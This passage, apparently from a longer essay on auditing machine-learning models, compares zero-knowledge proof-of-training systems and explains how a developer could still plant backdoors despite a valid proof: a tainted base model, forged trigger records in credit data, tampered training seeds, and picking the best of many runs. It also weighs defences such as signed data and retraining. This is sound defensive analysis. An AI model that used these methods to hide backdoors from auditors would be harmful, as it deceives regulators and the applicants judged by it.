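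| *zkDL*, 2023 | Network with 10 million weights, 64 examples per step | Under 1 s per step | – |
| Kaizen, 2024 | Image classifier with 10 million weights, 16 images per step | 15 min per step | 0.13 s for the whole run |
| *VeriLoRA*, 2025 | Add-on for models with 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 min per step | 14% to 31% of the proving time |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, 2025 | Add-on for a model of unreported size, 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 s per step | 0.18 s for the whole run |

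At these speeds, Kaizen would take 104 days for 10,000 steps. VeriLoRA would take up to 29 days on one GPU, and the last system in the table would take about two days at its faster setting, on two to four GPUs.

When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves, a single step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has. They estimated the overhead at about a thousand times the running time of the step itself. If the same factor applied to training a large language model from scratch, proving a one-month run would take the same machines another 80 years.

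This is why *zkLLMPoT* proves a test result for the finished weights instead of proving the training of language models. The auditor picks texts after the developer has committed to the model, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, the parts of the calculation that the prototype covers took 131 seconds. Random texts will miss a rare trigger in this test as well.

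### What the developer still chooses

A complete proof of training rules out some ways of planting a backdoor. The developer can't write one into the weights after training or add secret training steps between the starting weights and the commitment.

A proof of training covers only what happens after its starting point. A proof of fine-tuning starts from a base model that somebody else may have trained, or that the developer may have trained in private, and any backdoor in the base model is still there at the end. The developer could also train a slanted model in private, use it to write the answers in the training data, and then give a valid proof that it trained a second model on those answers.

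Manipulating the training data is the easiest way to get around the proof. The developer of the credit model could add a few hundred invented borrowers who asked for amounts with the right last digits and all repaid. The training program would correctly learn the pattern, and the proof would pass. Data forging against a known audit set works in the same way. The developer could also manipulate the objective, for example by counting a wrongly approved loan as ten times worse in some districts than in others. But an auditor can read the objective because the program is public, while the data are hidden behind a commitment.

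The developer must not choose the random numbers used in training, even if the data and program are the prescribed ones. A developer can plant the white-box backdoors that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues described in 2022 by running the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampering only with its randomness. The resulting model would pass a proof of training that let the developer choose the seed. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies. The client can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

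The developer should have to commit to its data and program before it learns the seed, so that it can't tailor them to the seed. Someone also has to limit the number of attempts, because honest runs with different seeds produce slightly different models, and a developer that trains 50 can keep the one that suits it best. A public log could list each seed when the servers issue it, together with the commitment to the data, so that the developer would have to explain why it abandoned the other 49 runs.

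Simple models offer a way round the problem of the seed. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that the finished weights are close to the best possible ones, and ignore how the developer got there. This works when the training problem has a single best solution W\*, as logistic regression does with a suitable penalty on large weights. One way to bound the distance uses the gradient ∇L, the list of numbers that shows how the training loss L changes with each weight. The gradient is zero at W\*, and moving a distance d away from W\* changes it by at least μd, where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. Therefore

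‖W − W\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(W)‖ / μ.

If the gradient at the committed weights has length 0.001 and μ is 0.1, the weights are within 0.01 of the best ones, whatever seed the developer used. The developer only has to prove one gradient calculation over the data. This method doesn't extend to deep networks, because they have no single best solution. It also doesn't check the data itself.

### Controlling the data

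A lender could train its model only on borrower histories that a third party, such as a credit bureau, has signed. The proof of training would include a check that every record carries a valid signature, which would exclude the invented borrowers. This depends on the bureau being honest and accurate, and checking the signatures adds computation to the proof.

Genuine records can still mislead if the developer chooses which ones to include. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 past borrowers in a district repaid their loans. If the developer leaves out 600 of those who repaid, the default rate in the training data rises from 10% to 25%, even though every remaining record has a valid signature. To prevent this, the bureau would have to commit to its complete list of records, and the developer would have to prove that it used every record that met a published rule.

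Publishing the training data lets anyone look for such gaps. However, a lender can't publish its customers' loan histories, and removing the names may not be enough to protect them. Developers of language models have other reasons to refuse, such as copyright and competition. Their datasets are also so large that nobody could read more than a tiny part, so a developer might still hide a few poisoned documents in the published data.

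A regulator could also repeat the training. If the arithmetic is exactly reproducible, a second run with the same data and seed gives the same weights, and the regulator only has to compare the commitments. This takes one extra training run instead of a thousand. For a credit model it might take minutes on an ordinary computer, and the regulator could examine the data at the same time. The lender would have to show the regulator its data and weights in confidence, and applicants would have to trust the regulator. I suspect this would be better than a proof of training for most lenders, but few outsiders could afford to repeat the training of a large language model.

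An independent developer could instead train a second model, using its own data and random numbers, and run it alongside the first. The two models would then probably give different decisions on an application with a trigger, even if nobody knew what the trigger was. But honestly trained models also disagree. If two credit models gave the same decision 94% of the time, as Bordt and colleagues found for a pair of medical models, somebody would have to review 6% of all applications.

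Open weights let clients and researchers test the model as much as they like, apply their own defences, and reconstruct a poisoned backdoor once they have examples of its trigger. If the lender published its weights, it would lose its trade secret, and applicants could learn to game the score. The reseller's client already has these benefits because the weights of Meta's Llama models are open, but Meta hasn't published the training data or a proof of training, so the client has to trust Meta about how the models were trained.
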